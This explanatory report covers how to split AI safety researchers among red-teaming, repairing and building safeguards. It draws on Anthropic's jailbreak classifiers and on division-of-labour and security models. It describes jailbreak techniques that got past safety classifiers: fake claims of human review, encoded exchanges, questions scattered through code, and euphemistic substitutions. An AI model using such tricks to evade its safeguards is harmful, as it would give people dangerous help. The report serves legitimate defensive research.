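# Dividing researchers between attacking, defending and building AI safety techniques

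## The three kinds of work and the decision to be made

AI safety research produces techniques, which are methods for making an AI system safe or for showing whether it is safe. Examples include training procedures, filters on a model's answers, and audits before release. Researchers do three kinds of work on techniques. Building means devising a new technique or replacing the principle behind an old one. Attacking, also called red teaming or adversarial testing, means searching, with permission, for cases in which a technique fails. Defending means repairing the known flaws of an existing technique and keeping the repairs working. In this report, "attacker" means a researcher who attacks techniques, and "adversary" means a hostile outsider.

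Few people can do this work, and time they spend in one role is time they can't spend in the others. Somebody therefore has to choose a split, meaning the shares of the available researchers who attack, defend and build. The choice is harder than most staffing questions because the value of each role depends on what people in the other roles are doing.

### One technique from invention to use

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, learn during training to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of wording or disguising a request so that the model answers anyway. Safety teams worry most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most questions in a dangerous field, because a person without expertise could use one to get help with every step of making a chemical weapon, for example. Anthropic's technique against them, Constitutional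 Classifiers, is unusually well documented in public, though mostly by Anthropic itself.

A common way to fix a jailbreak is to train the model on successful attacks until it refuses them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried this and found that the training did not carry over reliably, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. They turned instead to classifiers, separate models that score the chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmfulness.

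The builders wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted content, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as the purification of restricted chemicals. A model without safety training generated questions and answers for each category, and the team made these more varied by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them. They trained two classifiers on these examples. The input classifier scores the user's request. The output classifier rescores the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word) and halts it once the score passes a threshold.

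Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack the prototype through a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and an estimated 183 took part actively. It gave them ten forbidden questions and a description of the system's architecture, and offered up to $15,000 per report. They submitted 113 reports over more than 3,000 estimated hours, but none got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. This result makes the system look better than it was, because the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In February 2025 the company let the public attack a guarded model for a week. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the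 first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

A defender starts from the flaws that attackers find. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a simple one found by government testers from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A note falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material was enough to get it past early classifiers. Anthropic patched the flaw.

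Retraining can undo an old repair, so besides patching a flaw, the defender has to check retention, which means whether the repair still works after later changes to the system. In one method, described by Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, developers turn attackers' findings into automated tests, which can then track a model's behaviour from version to version. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used old attacks in a similar way in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. When they added a new screening stage, they set its threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collections.

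### Where the roles blur

Some findings require more than a patch. The government testers also produced a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a form the classifiers missed, and Anthropic responded by restructuring the safeguard instead of just blocking that exploit.

Cunningham and colleagues describe such a rebuild in technical detail. Attackers had learned to scatter a forbidden question through harmless-looking code and have the model reassemble it, or to have the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". An output classifier that scores the answer alone easily misses the substitution, so the new "exchange classifier" scores the answer together with the request. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets usable detail on more than five of eight forbidden questions. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old design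 and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The rate per query fell by about half, while the computation needed for the safeguard rose by 50%. The improvement is uncertain because the old rate would produce only about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and if finds arrive at random, two or fewer would turn up by luck roughly one time in five.

The rebuild could count as either defending or building, because it repaired known flaws but also dropped the principle of judging requests and answers separately. It would be defending if a manager classified work by its motive, and building if they classified it by its product. Neither method is wrong, but two managers using different methods would record different splits between defending and building for the same laboratory.

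People also work in more than one role. The contribution list in Sharma and colleagues credits five researchers with developing automated attack pipelines, and four of them also led work on the classifiers or designed the training data. The attacks from those pipelines went into the training data, so an hour spent on them could count as both attacking and building. It therefore makes more sense to divide researchers' hours among the three kinds of work than to assign each researcher to one.

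Job titles help even less, because researchers and practitioners disagree about what red teaming is. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) objects that red teaming has narrowed from an exercise in critical thinking to a hunt for flaws in individual models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the term has become too broad and automated red teaming now overlaps with safety benchmarking. In *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teamers, participants at outsourcing firms described the work as adversarial simulation to detect technical risks, while another participant compared red teams to security guards. A headcount of "red teamers" will depend heavily on which of these people it includes.

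### The fixed pool and the marginal product

Suppose a laboratory has N full-time researchers working on safety techniques and assigns a of them to attacking, d to defending and b to building, so that a + d + b = N. N is fixed, and hiring is a separate decision. F(a, d, b) is the final result. The marginal product of a role is what one more researcher in that role adds to F if the numbers in the other roles stay the same.

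The rule for the best split comes from imagining one person changing jobs. If another attacker would add 5 units to the result and the last defender adds 3, moving someone from defending to attacking gains about 2. As more people move, the gap usually narrows, because the easy flaws go first and the remaining defenders become scarcer. Moves stop paying when the marginal products are equal:

∂F/∂a = ∂F/∂d = ∂F/∂b

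This equality must hold at any best split that leaves someone in every role, which economists call an interior optimum. The roles need not have equal numbers of people. For example, if twelve people are divided between a attackers and d defenders, and the result is proportional to a × d², the best split is four attackers and eight defenders.

Equal marginal products can also be the wrong target. If a role's first researcher would add less than the last researcher elsewhere, the best split leaves that role empty and the marginal products unequal. And where returns increase with numbers, so that a second person adds more than the first, a split with equal marginal products can be the worst one available. Attacking may have increasing returns over some range. Anthropic reports that outside testers who worked with it over a sustained period built up expertise and found more complex flaws than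 a single evaluation would. A laboratory with three safety researchers might then do better to rely on outside attackers than to assign one of the three to attacking.

The average yield of past work also doesn't show what more work would produce. The public trial of February 2025 yielded one universal jailbreak from about 3,700 hours of attacks, but all the full successes came in the last two days, so we can't infer from that ratio what another hundred hours would have found. The yield also depends on who the attackers are. When Cunningham and colleagues tested a two-stage version of the exchange classifier that used less compute, no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

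The value of adding another researcher to each kind of work also changes over time. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported over 1,700 hours of attacks on the finished redesign without a universal jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, recounts that a month later UK AISI developed an automated attack method that needs only a model's outward responses, and that in April its testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The two systems differ, so the hours are not comparable, but a division of researchers that was right in January may well have been wrong by April.

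The hardest part may be deciding what F measures. The two-stage version had almost the same rate of high-risk vulnerabilities as the earlier exchange classifier (0.00878 against 0.00885 per thousand queries) but used less than a fifth of the computing power. The work that went into it added almost nothing if F measures only robustness, but a great deal if F also includes whether a company can afford to run the safeguard. Any claim about the best split depends on a choice like this, which people often leave unstated.

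### Substitutes and complements

Two lines of work are substitutes when progress on one lowers the value of further progress on the other, and complements when it raises that value. Rival methods for the same task are the standard example of substitutes, since either method can do the task. The philosopher Philip Kitcher's model of dividing scientists concerns such rivals.

The difference is easy to see with probabilities. Let one line of work succeed with chance P and another, independently, with chance Q. If either success is enough, the overall chance is 1 − (1 − P)(1 − Q), and raising P by a small amount x adds x(1 − Q). If both must succeed, the overall chance is P × Q, and the same effort adds xQ. Suppose one more researcher raises P by 0.05:

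| Chance that the other line succeeds | Gain if either will do | Gain if both must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.045 |

An extra researcher on one line of work is worth most when a rival line looks weak or a complementary line is in good shape. If two lines are complements, neglecting either one wastes the effort put into the other.

Attacking and defending are mostly complements. Finding a flaw doesn't strengthen a safeguard unless someone repairs the flaw, and defenders have little to repair without attackers' findings. Feedback, the use of those findings by the people who repair or build, links the two. Information from defenders also helps attackers. Anthropic gave government testers architecture details and live classifier scores, and judged that this let them target promising areas instead of searching blindly. The company had no comparison group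 of testers without that access, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The relationship between defending and building is harder to define, because building can partly replace defensive work but also create more of it. The exchange classifier addressed a whole class of attacks that defenders would otherwise have had to patch one at a time. But a new technique also has new flaws, which defenders then have to fix. How much repair work a new technique saves and how much it creates seems to be one of the main factors that determine the best split of researchers.

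### Who has to decide

A laboratory head controls all three roles and can order that findings be sent to the people who need them. The usual aim is a safeguard that works and is cheap enough to deploy, but outside pressure can suddenly change the priorities. According to CNAS, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after reports of a jailbreak whose severity remained in dispute, and the company cut off public access altogether. The model returned on July 1 with added safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. During those weeks, Anthropic presumably gained far more from an hour of repair than from an hour spent on next year's technique.

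A funder considers a larger pool of researchers, most of whom it does not pay. If laboratories already employ defenders for their own products, a grant for more defenders may add little. Money for attackers independent of any laboratory may add more, because even a skilled in-house attacker lacks that independence. Ahmad and colleagues list independence among the benefits of outside testers because it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest.

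Governments can find an attack useful even if nobody knows how to fix the flaw it exposes, because the flaw is evidence for a regulator deciding whether to allow a release. UK AISI says its work on safeguards is meant both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. The post *Red teaming* imagines a regulator putting an AI system on trial, with the laboratory as defendant and the attackers as prosecution.

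A researcher choosing a career barely changes the overall split between attacking, defending and building, so they can take that split as given and ask where one more person with their skills would add most. Someone with a rare talent for finding flaws may add most as an attacker, even if the field already has too many attackers.

### What evidence there is

Nobody has directly measured the best three-way split. Doing so would take several comparable pools of researchers, each working on the same safety problem under a different split, with a common measure of the results. The available evidence is less direct. Formal models derive a best split from assumed return functions, which relate the output of a line of work, or its chance of success, to the number of people on it. Counts of papers and people show a field's actual split, which may not be the best one. Controlled experiments can vary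 attack or feedback while holding other conditions steady, though usually on a small scale. Contests between separate teams test techniques against attackers who had no part in building them. The records of research organisations such as Anthropic show real researchers at work over months or years, but they can't be compared with what the same people would have achieved under a different split.

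## Models of dividing scientists between rival methods

The best-known formal model of dividing researchers comes from the philosophy of science. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or they can guess and build tinker-toy models. They all agree that X-rays give a chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building would have worked, so they still haven't found the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better if some had used the less promising method.

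Kitcher asks how a ruler with complete control of the scientific workforce would divide it. Viola (2015) points out in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that Kitcher drew on work that Charles Peirce wrote in 1879 for a real superintendent of science.

### Kitcher's formula

Suppose each of N workers uses one of two methods. The return function p₁(n) is the chance that method I delivers the answer when n people work on it, and p₂(N − n) is the chance that method II does when the other N − n work on it. Kitcher assumes that each function starts at zero, rises with the number of workers and levels off at a ceiling (p₁ or p₂), which is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers. He also assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the community's chance of getting the answer is p₁(n) + p₂(N − n).

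His first return function is

p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where k measures how quickly the method responds to extra workers. If k = 0.05, each new worker closes about 5% of the gap between the method's current chance and its ceiling, so the first worker adds the most and every later one adds a little less.

The best split makes the marginal products equal:

p₁ke^(−kn) = p₂ke^(−k(N − n))

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

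n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

Suppose method I has a ceiling of 0.6 and method II a ceiling of 0.3, with k = 0.05 for both. For a pool of 100 people, the formula gives n = (5 + 0.69)/0.1, or about 57 on method I, which leaves 43 on method II. For a pool of 10 it gives about 12, more than the pool holds, so all ten should use method I. Method II should get workers only when kN exceeds ln p₁ − ln p₂, which in this example means a pool of about 14 or more.

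A method with half the promise still gets 43% of the people because the formula gives the better method half the pool plus a fixed bonus, which here is about seven people whatever the pool's size. With 1,000 workers, the best split would be about 507 to 493, because both methods would be so crowded that their difference in promise would hardly affect what another person could add.

Dividing people between the methods matters more than the exact split. With 57 people on method I and 43 on method II, the community has an 83.0% chance of finding the answer, compared with 59.6% if everyone works on method I. An even split gives 82.6%, so a manager who wrongly believed the two methods equally promising would lose less than half a percentage point. The assumption that the two methods can't both succeed has a larger effect. If they succeeded or failed independently, some of the work on method II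 would duplicate a success of method I, and the best split would move to about 62 and 38.

### Methods that need a critical mass

The first worker on a method is often not the most productive, because a lone researcher may get nowhere until enough colleagues have joined. Kitcher's second return function is S-shaped to allow for this:

p(n) = p(3n² − 2n³/kN)/(k²N²) for n < kN, and p(n) = p for n ≥ kN

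Here k instead means the share of the pool that a method needs to reach its ceiling, so a smaller k means a more responsive method. With 100 workers and k = 0.7, a method needs 70 people to reach its ceiling. If method II has a ceiling of 0.3, its first five people raise the chance of success by 0.4 percentage points, while five people joining a group of thirty raise it by 3.2 points.

If k is below one half, the pool is large enough to bring both methods to their ceilings, so the community should divide. If k is 1 or more, everyone should work on the better method. If k is between one half and 1, the best split leaves both methods short of their ceilings. For example, with ceilings of 0.6 for method I and 0.3 for method II, k = 0.7 and 100 people, the best split puts 60 people on method I and 40 on method II, for an overall chance of success of about 75%. Giving method I the 70 people it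 needs to reach its ceiling would lower that chance to about 72%, because the last ten would add more on method II.

This matters most for small fields, because a split that suits a large field can be a bad model for a small one. If a line of work needs 70 people wherever it is done, a pool of 60 should concentrate on one line, even though a pool of 100 should pursue two.

### Individual choice and credit for being first

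Scientists mostly choose their own projects, and Kitcher shows why those choices can go wrong. If each person picks the intrinsically better method, everyone picks method I. The same can happen if each person considers the current numbers and joins whichever method would then have the higher chance of success, because a crowded good method can still have a higher chance than an empty weaker one. The community needs each newcomer to compare how much they would add to each method's chance of success, rather than the total chances.

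Kitcher then imagines scientists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone working on it has an equal chance of the prize, so a person's chance of winning with method I is p₁(n)/n. Crowding therefore makes a method less attractive. Scientists keep switching until nobody would gain by moving. With the first return function, Kitcher calculates that this happens when about p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) people work on method I, provided k is large enough. In the example of 100 workers, this approximation puts 67 people on the better method, while the exact solution puts 72 there and gives an overall chance of success of 81%. The selfish community does almost as well as the ideal one and far better than the high-minded one.

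The prize works less well when methods need a critical mass. Suppose each method needs 30 people out of 100 and everyone is on method I. Each person has a 0.6% chance of the prize, and anyone who switched alone would have about a 0.1% chance, so nobody switches. Eight people who switched together would each have a slightly better chance than if they stayed, so Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors who can take their whole group with them might be useful.

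Michael Strevens developed the argument about credit in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). The priority rule gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and none to those close behind. Strevens argues that this helps society divide its researchers efficiently when a second success adds little to the first, even though it looks wasteful and unfair. He compares it with a scheme he calls Marge, which rewards each scientist in proportion to how much they add to their own project's chance of success. In the independent version of the worked example, 57 people would choose the better method under Marge, when the best number is about 62, because Marge also rewards successes that would only duplicate someone else's. The priority rule draws more people to the stronger project than Marge does.

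However, the rule depends on credit going to the right person. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider object that no central body hands out credit. Individual scientists give it to whomever they first hear about, and news travels through social networks in which some people are much better placed than others. Rubin and Schneider argue that this can disadvantage marginalised groups and pull the division of labour away from the optimum. According to Viola's summary, Strevens later described a related problem. When there is no objective measure of a project's success, scientists depend on their peers' opinion of it, so they avoid unpopular projects and crowd into the mainstream.

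### What scientists know about each other

These models assume that everyone knows how many people work on each project and how each project responds to labour. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) tested both assumptions by simulation. It scattered 500 simulated scientists over a surface of 35 by 35 units, where distance represented difficulty of communication, and let each choose between an easier project and a harder one under the Marge scheme. Scientists who could see the whole surface divided themselves well. When they could see no further than 12 units, most chose the easier project, and below 7 units nobody chose the harder one. Scientists who can see only a few colleagues underestimate how many people work on a project, so they overestimate what they would add to it.

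Mistakes about the return functions did less harm. Muldoon and Weisberg gave the scientists different beliefs about how easy each project was, which were correct on average but scattered around the true value. With the widest scatter they tried, which was as large as the harder project's true value, 7% of the scientists chose the wrong project. This rose to almost 12% when the gap between the projects was larger. When there were only 50 scientists, about 17% chose the wrong project even with the smallest scatter, but this time too many chose the harder one.

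They also doubt that a return function can describe anything objective, because a research programme either rests on sound assumptions or doesn't. Its true chance of success is therefore one or zero, and a figure like 0.6 can only be someone's subjective estimate. Kitcher anticipated part of this criticism. He replies that scientists do have a rough sense that a method is overcrowded or needs more people, and that exact probabilities idealise such judgements. That seems a fair defence of the model as an explanation, but it doesn't tell a manager how to estimate those probabilities.

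How much these objections matter depends on who is deciding. The head of one laboratory knows who is working on what, so the more damaging result hardly applies to them. Funders and students choosing a field know much less about this, and should expect the obvious projects to be more crowded than they look.

Better communication can also make scientists less likely to settle on the truth. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg 2010) describes simulations by Kevin Zollman in which scientists learn from their own experiments and from the colleagues they are connected to. Groups in which each scientist heard from only two neighbours settled on the truth more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone. When the fully connected groups did get it right, they were about five times faster.

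### Searching an unknown landscape

In Kitcher's model, scientists choose from a fixed list of methods. In Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), they explore a 101-by-101 grid instead. Each square is a research approach, and its height is the importance of what that approach would reveal. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills. "Followers" move towards better squares that others have already visited, while "mavericks" prefer unvisited ones. In simulations, 400 followers explored only 17% of the valuable squares in 1,000 rounds, while 400 mavericks explored 90% in 200 rounds. Weisberg and Muldoon also reported that a few mavericks led the followers to find much more, which seemed a strong argument for mixing the two types.

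The argument that mavericks help followers depended partly on programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, read the original code and found that followers would move to a visited square of equal height, although the published rule required a higher one. On flat ground, a follower therefore moved back and forth between two squares for the rest of the run. Mavericks appeared to help because they freed followers trapped by this error. With the error corrected, 100 followers explored 23% of the valuable squares on their own and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mixed group did better only because the mavericks made discoveries themselves.

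Later work suggests caution about these models. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced the 2009 results in another programming language but found that small changes in the agents' rules can have important effects. *Better than Best* uses a landscape with many peaks and finds that a group can do better if its members copy a neighbour who is ahead of them, rather than always copying the best one. Copying the best can commit everyone too early to a mediocre solution. Some of these models still support keeping several approaches going, but none supports a particular ratio of mavericks to followers.

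### The cost of moving people

In Kitcher's model, scientists can switch methods without losing time or effort. Viola, following the philosopher Alvin Goldman, objects that switching can take weeks or months of training, and that some scientists may never switch. A community that wants several methods should therefore divide people between them when it trains and hires them, because moving people later means training them again.

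In the example of 100 workers, moving seven people from an even split to the optimum raises the chance of success by 0.4 percentage points. The time lost to retraining them outweighs this gain if it exceeds about a third of the time available for the project. A badly lopsided split is still worth correcting. Switching between attacking and building may also take less retraining than switching between scientific methods, as the overlap between the two groups at Anthropic suggests.

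Viola also points out that funders partly determine how scientists are divided between methods. The European Commission funded the Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate a brain on computers, and in 2014 almost 800 scientists signed a letter asking the Commission to reconsider how it had allocated the money. Funders can't assign scientists to methods as Kitcher's ruler can, but where research is expensive they can decide which methods are practical.

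### Producing results and checking them

It took six years for anyone to publish the errors in the landscape model, and Kitcher's model leaves out this kind of checking. He assumes that any answer a method delivers is "recognizably either correct or incorrect". That assumption fails for AI safety techniques, which is why people need to attack them. A builder may have a technique that appears to work but be unable to know whether it does until someone has tried hard to break it. The closest analogue in science is the division between producing new results and repeating earlier studies to see whether their results hold (replication).

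The priority rule discourages replication because it gives no credit for being second. A second success can add a great deal if the first may have been a mistake, but Strevens's defence of the rule assumes that it adds little. Competition to be first may also make the original work worse. *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* notes that eLife and all the PLoS journals began to accept findings identical to ones already published, partly because of fears that scientists were doing sloppy work to avoid being beaten.

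In *Who Should Do Replication Labor?* (2018), the philosopher of science Felipe Romero proposes separating "discovery researchers", who produce new findings, from "confirmation researchers", who mainly replicate and reanalyse them. Confirmation researchers would have their own reward system, so that their careers wouldn't depend on how their checks turned out. Attackers are in a closely similar position, because an attacker who earns credit only for breaking things has little reason to report carefully that a technique held up. Romero argues from incentives and doesn't say how many people each group should have.

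Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath's *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) treats the choice of methods as an evolutionary process. In its simulation, laboratories test new hypotheses or retest published ones, and copy the methods of the laboratories that publish most. Methods get worse over time because careless work produces more papers. Replication slows this decline but doesn't stop it. For AI safety, this suggests that adding attackers may not make up for a system that rewards builders for the number of techniques they produce.

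Neither work gives a best split, but a simple example shows what it would depend on. Suppose 100 researchers either build or attack. A builder devises one technique a year, and an attacker can test four and always spots one that doesn't work. Nine in ten techniques work. Each working technique adds one unit of value, and each failed one that goes into use subtracts L units. If everyone builds, the result is 90 − 10L. If 80 build and 20 attack, the attackers test every technique and reject the failures, so the result is 72. The attackers are therefore worth having when a failure does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a success does good. If only half of the techniques work, the threshold falls to 0.2. The example overstates the value of attackers by assuming they miss no flaws, but understates it by ignoring that some of the flaws they find can be repaired.

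Checkers also help a field only if other researchers notice the flaws they find. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in a well-known proof by John von Neumann about the foundations of quantum mechanics. Her criticism had no impact at the time, according to Rubin and Schneider, and the credit went to John Bell, who made the same point in 1964.

### From rival methods to attacking and building

Kitcher's formula applies fairly directly to choices within a single role. Builders may have two competing designs for a safeguard, or attackers may choose between automated tools and attacks devised by people, and in both cases one success may be enough. The formula fails between roles because Kitcher's methods are substitutes for each other, whereas attacking has no value without something to attack. Under his sum, a team would get credit for attacks on techniques that nobody had built.

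The same ingredients can be combined differently. Leave defenders aside and let b people build and a people attack, with both roles following the first return function and the same k. Let s be the share of a technique's value that depends on attacking it, so that an unattacked technique is worth 1 − s times as much as a thoroughly attacked one. The result is then

F = (1 − e^(−kb)) × (1 − s + s(1 − e^(−ka)))

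With no builders F is zero, however many attackers there are. Setting the marginal products equal gives

b = (kN − ln s)/2k

This has the same form as Kitcher's formula, with ln(1/s) in place of ln(p₁/p₂). The best split no longer depends on how promising one role is compared with the other. It depends on how much an unattacked technique is worth. With k = 0.05 the formula gives these splits:

| Share of value that depends on attack (s) | Pool of 10: builders / attackers | Pool of 100: builders / attackers |
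|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 / 5 | 50 / 50 |
| 0.5 | 10 / 0 | 57 / 43 |
| 0.1 | 10 / 0 | 73 / 27 |

These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured k or s for AI safety work and the two roles probably respond to extra people at different rates. If attacking reached its ceiling three times as fast as building and s were 1, the best split of 100 people would be about 70 builders and 30 attackers. But the comparison shows that advice for a large field may not suit a small team. If both roles respond at the same rate and s is 0.5, a pool of 100 should have 43 attackers and a pool of 10 should have none. At that same rate, when s is 1, half the people should attack whatever the size of the pool.

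The value of s also depends on what people do with the attackers' findings. If the findings only show which techniques to avoid, they may be very useful to someone with a safer alternative, but much less useful to a laboratory that has only one safeguard and intends to use it anyway.

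## Models of finding and repairing flaws

The model of builders and attackers above includes no one who repairs flaws. Computer security researchers have studied repair for decades, because software companies also have to choose between looking for flaws and fixing them. Most of the resulting models leave out builders, so they can't determine how to divide researchers among all three roles, but they show what the balance between attacking and defending depends on.

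### How long it takes to close every attack

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) ask when repeated testing and repair will protect an AI system completely. They start with a fixed list of N possible attacks and make three assumptions. In every round, testers have a chance of at least ε of finding any given attack that still works. Before the next round begins, defenders close every attack the testers found. Closed attacks stay closed, which is the property called retention above.

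Any one attack then survives a round with a chance of at most 1 − ε, and survives t rounds with a chance of at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one of the N attacks survives can't be more than the sum of their separate chances, so

P(some attack still works after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t ≤ Ne^(−εt)

Let δ be the risk of having missed something that the defender will accept. Setting Ne^(−εt) equal to δ and solving for t gives a number of rounds that is always enough:

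t = ln(N/δ)/ε

With 1,000 attacks, a 2% chance of finding each one per round and a 5% risk of missing something, this is ln(20,000)/0.02, or 496 rounds after rounding up. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Case | Rounds that suffice |
|---|---|
| N = 1,000, ε = 0.02, δ = 0.05 | 496 |
| Chance of discovery doubled (ε = 0.04) | 248 |
| Number of attacks halved (N = 500) | 461 |
| Accepted risk cut to 1% (δ = 0.01) | 576 |
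| Only half of repairs work | 991 |

Doubling the chance of discovery halves the time, but halving the number of attacks saves only 7% of it, because the time grows with the logarithm of N. Most of the time is spent waiting for the last few attacks to be closed, and starting with fewer attacks does little to shorten that wait. If the goal is to close every attack, this seems to favour hiring attackers over hiring builders who can devise techniques with fewer flaws. That advantage disappears if harm depends on how many attacks are open and for how long. The expected number of open attacks, summed over all rounds, is at most N/ε, which is 50,000 attack-rounds in the first case, and halving N reduces it exactly as much as doubling ε does.

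The last row of the table relaxes the assumption that every repair works. Majumdar and Chavan show that if each repair succeeds with probability r, and failed repairs don't undo earlier ones, εr replaces ε in the formula. This gives a simple model of how to split a team between attackers and defenders. Suppose that in a team of 20, each attacker adds 0.2 percentage points to ε and each defender adds 5 points to r. The bound is lowest, at 991 rounds, with ten people in each role, because that split maximizes εr. With 15 attackers and 5 defenders, or the reverse, it is 1,321 rounds. But r can't exceed 1. If each defender added 12.5 points, eight would be enough to make every repair succeed, so the best split would be 12 attackers and 8 defenders.

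A repair may also block attacks other than the one that prompted it. Majumdar and Chavan consider a tester who tries one attack at random in each round. If there are 1,000 attacks and each repair blocks only one, their formula gives an average of 7,485 rounds to block them all. The first 500 take about 693 of those rounds, and the last one takes 1,000. If the attacks fall into 50 families of 20 and each repair blocks a whole family, the average drops to 225 rounds. A tester whose repairs each block one attack would have to work 33 times faster to match that.

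Rebuilding a defense, as Anthropic did with its exchange classifier, could therefore be worth far more than adding attackers. But the gain depends on repairs covering a whole family of flaws, which Anthropic's earlier training against jailbreaks did not do reliably.

### Harm, growth and forgetting

The bound is on the number of rounds until the last attack is closed, and it leaves out any harm done before then. With ε at 0.02, an attack can stay open for 50 rounds on average, and adversaries may use it throughout. An organisation can even learn of an attack because an adversary has used it. The model treats this like any other discovery, but Majumdar and Chavan acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover the initial harm.

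The list of attacks also grows. A model that accepts longer conversations or gains access to new tools is open to attacks that were impossible before. Majumdar and Chavan prove that each attack will eventually be closed if testers keep a fixed chance of finding it, but some other attack may be open at every moment. In a simple extension where five new attacks become possible in each round and testers have a 2% chance of finding each open one, the number of open attacks settles at about 250. Doubling the chance of discovery reduces it to about 125, but no constant rate of testing brings it to zero.

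Repairs that later fail have a similar effect. Suppose each closed attack has a 0.1% chance per round of working again, perhaps because someone has retrained the model. About 48 of the 1,000 attacks will then be open at any time, however long the work continues. Either doubling the chance of discovery or halving the chance that a repair later fails would halve that number. A defender who only reruns old attacks and restores lost repairs can therefore be as useful as an attacker who finds new ones.

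The assumption that ε never falls is also doubtful, because attackers turn to newer systems and the flaws that remain are often the hard ones. Majumdar and Chavan show that a flaw will still eventually be found if the chance of discovery falls, as long as the chances across all rounds add up to infinity. If the chance of finding a flaw in each round is 1% divided by the round number, someone will eventually find it. If it is 1% divided by the square of the round number, there is a 98% chance that nobody ever will. A laboratory that keeps a testing programme running can still fail this condition if it tests old systems too rarely.

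A filter that blocks every request would satisfy the theorem, so for practical use Majumdar and Chavan propose checking each update against two growing collections, one of attacks it must block and one of harmless requests it must allow. The first Constitutional Classifiers prototype refused many harmless requests, so it would have failed the second check.

### Preventing a compromise or ending it quickly

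In their second model, Majumdar and Chavan study how a defender should spend money when an adversary is looking for the same flaw. The model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the other sees the plan before acting. Security agencies have used such games to schedule patrols at airports. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using these games to assign scarce reviewers to the fields in which people use AI, such as medicine and law, but they don't work out an allocation.

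In Majumdar and Chavan's game, the defender spends resources on a discovery rate m and a repair rate μ. "Discovery" means finding a flaw and neutralising it before the adversary can use it, so it covers the work of both the researchers who attack safety techniques and the defenders who act on their findings. "Repair" means ending a compromise that has already begun, so it covers emergency response.

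The adversary searches at a rate x, which costs c per unit, and gains v for each unit of time that a compromise lasts. Its chance of finding the flaw first is x/(x + m), and a compromise lasts 1/μ on average. The adversary therefore chooses x to maximise

(v/μ) × x/(x + m) − cx

Setting the derivative to zero gives x + m = √(θm/μ), where θ = v/c measures how profitable attacks are. Substituting this back gives

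chance of compromise = 1 − √(mμ/θ)

expected time compromised = (1/μ) × (1 − √(mμ/θ))

Once mμ reaches θ, the adversary does best by not searching. Discovery and repair contribute equally to that deterrence, but repair also shortens any compromise that still occurs.

In Majumdar and Chavan's numerical experiments, both rates start at 1, v is 4, and the defender loses 8 for each unit of time compromised. Raising the discovery rate by 1 costs 0.6 and raising the repair rate by 1 costs 1.2. The best investments are:

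| Adversary's cost (c) | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Extra spent on discovery | Extra spent on repair | Chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 0 | 1.68 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 2.30 | 0.13 | 1.56 | 58% |
| 0.6 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.59 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When attacks are cheapest, the defender spends all the extra money on faster repair, even though repair costs twice as much per unit as discovery. The adversary searches so hard that it will probably find a flaw first anyway, so a little more discovery changes few outcomes. At the starting rates, a small sum spent on discovery would save about 1.2 times its cost, while the same sum spent on repair would save about 6 times. The defender's total cost, including losses, is 4.10, compared with 6.57 if it could buy only discovery. When attacks cost more, the defender can afford to deter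 them, and most of the extra money goes to discovery.

Majumdar and Chavan describe these figures as illustrations and did not fit them to real attacks. If AI is making attacks cheaper, the model supports moving money towards emergency response, but only where ending a compromise also ends the harm.
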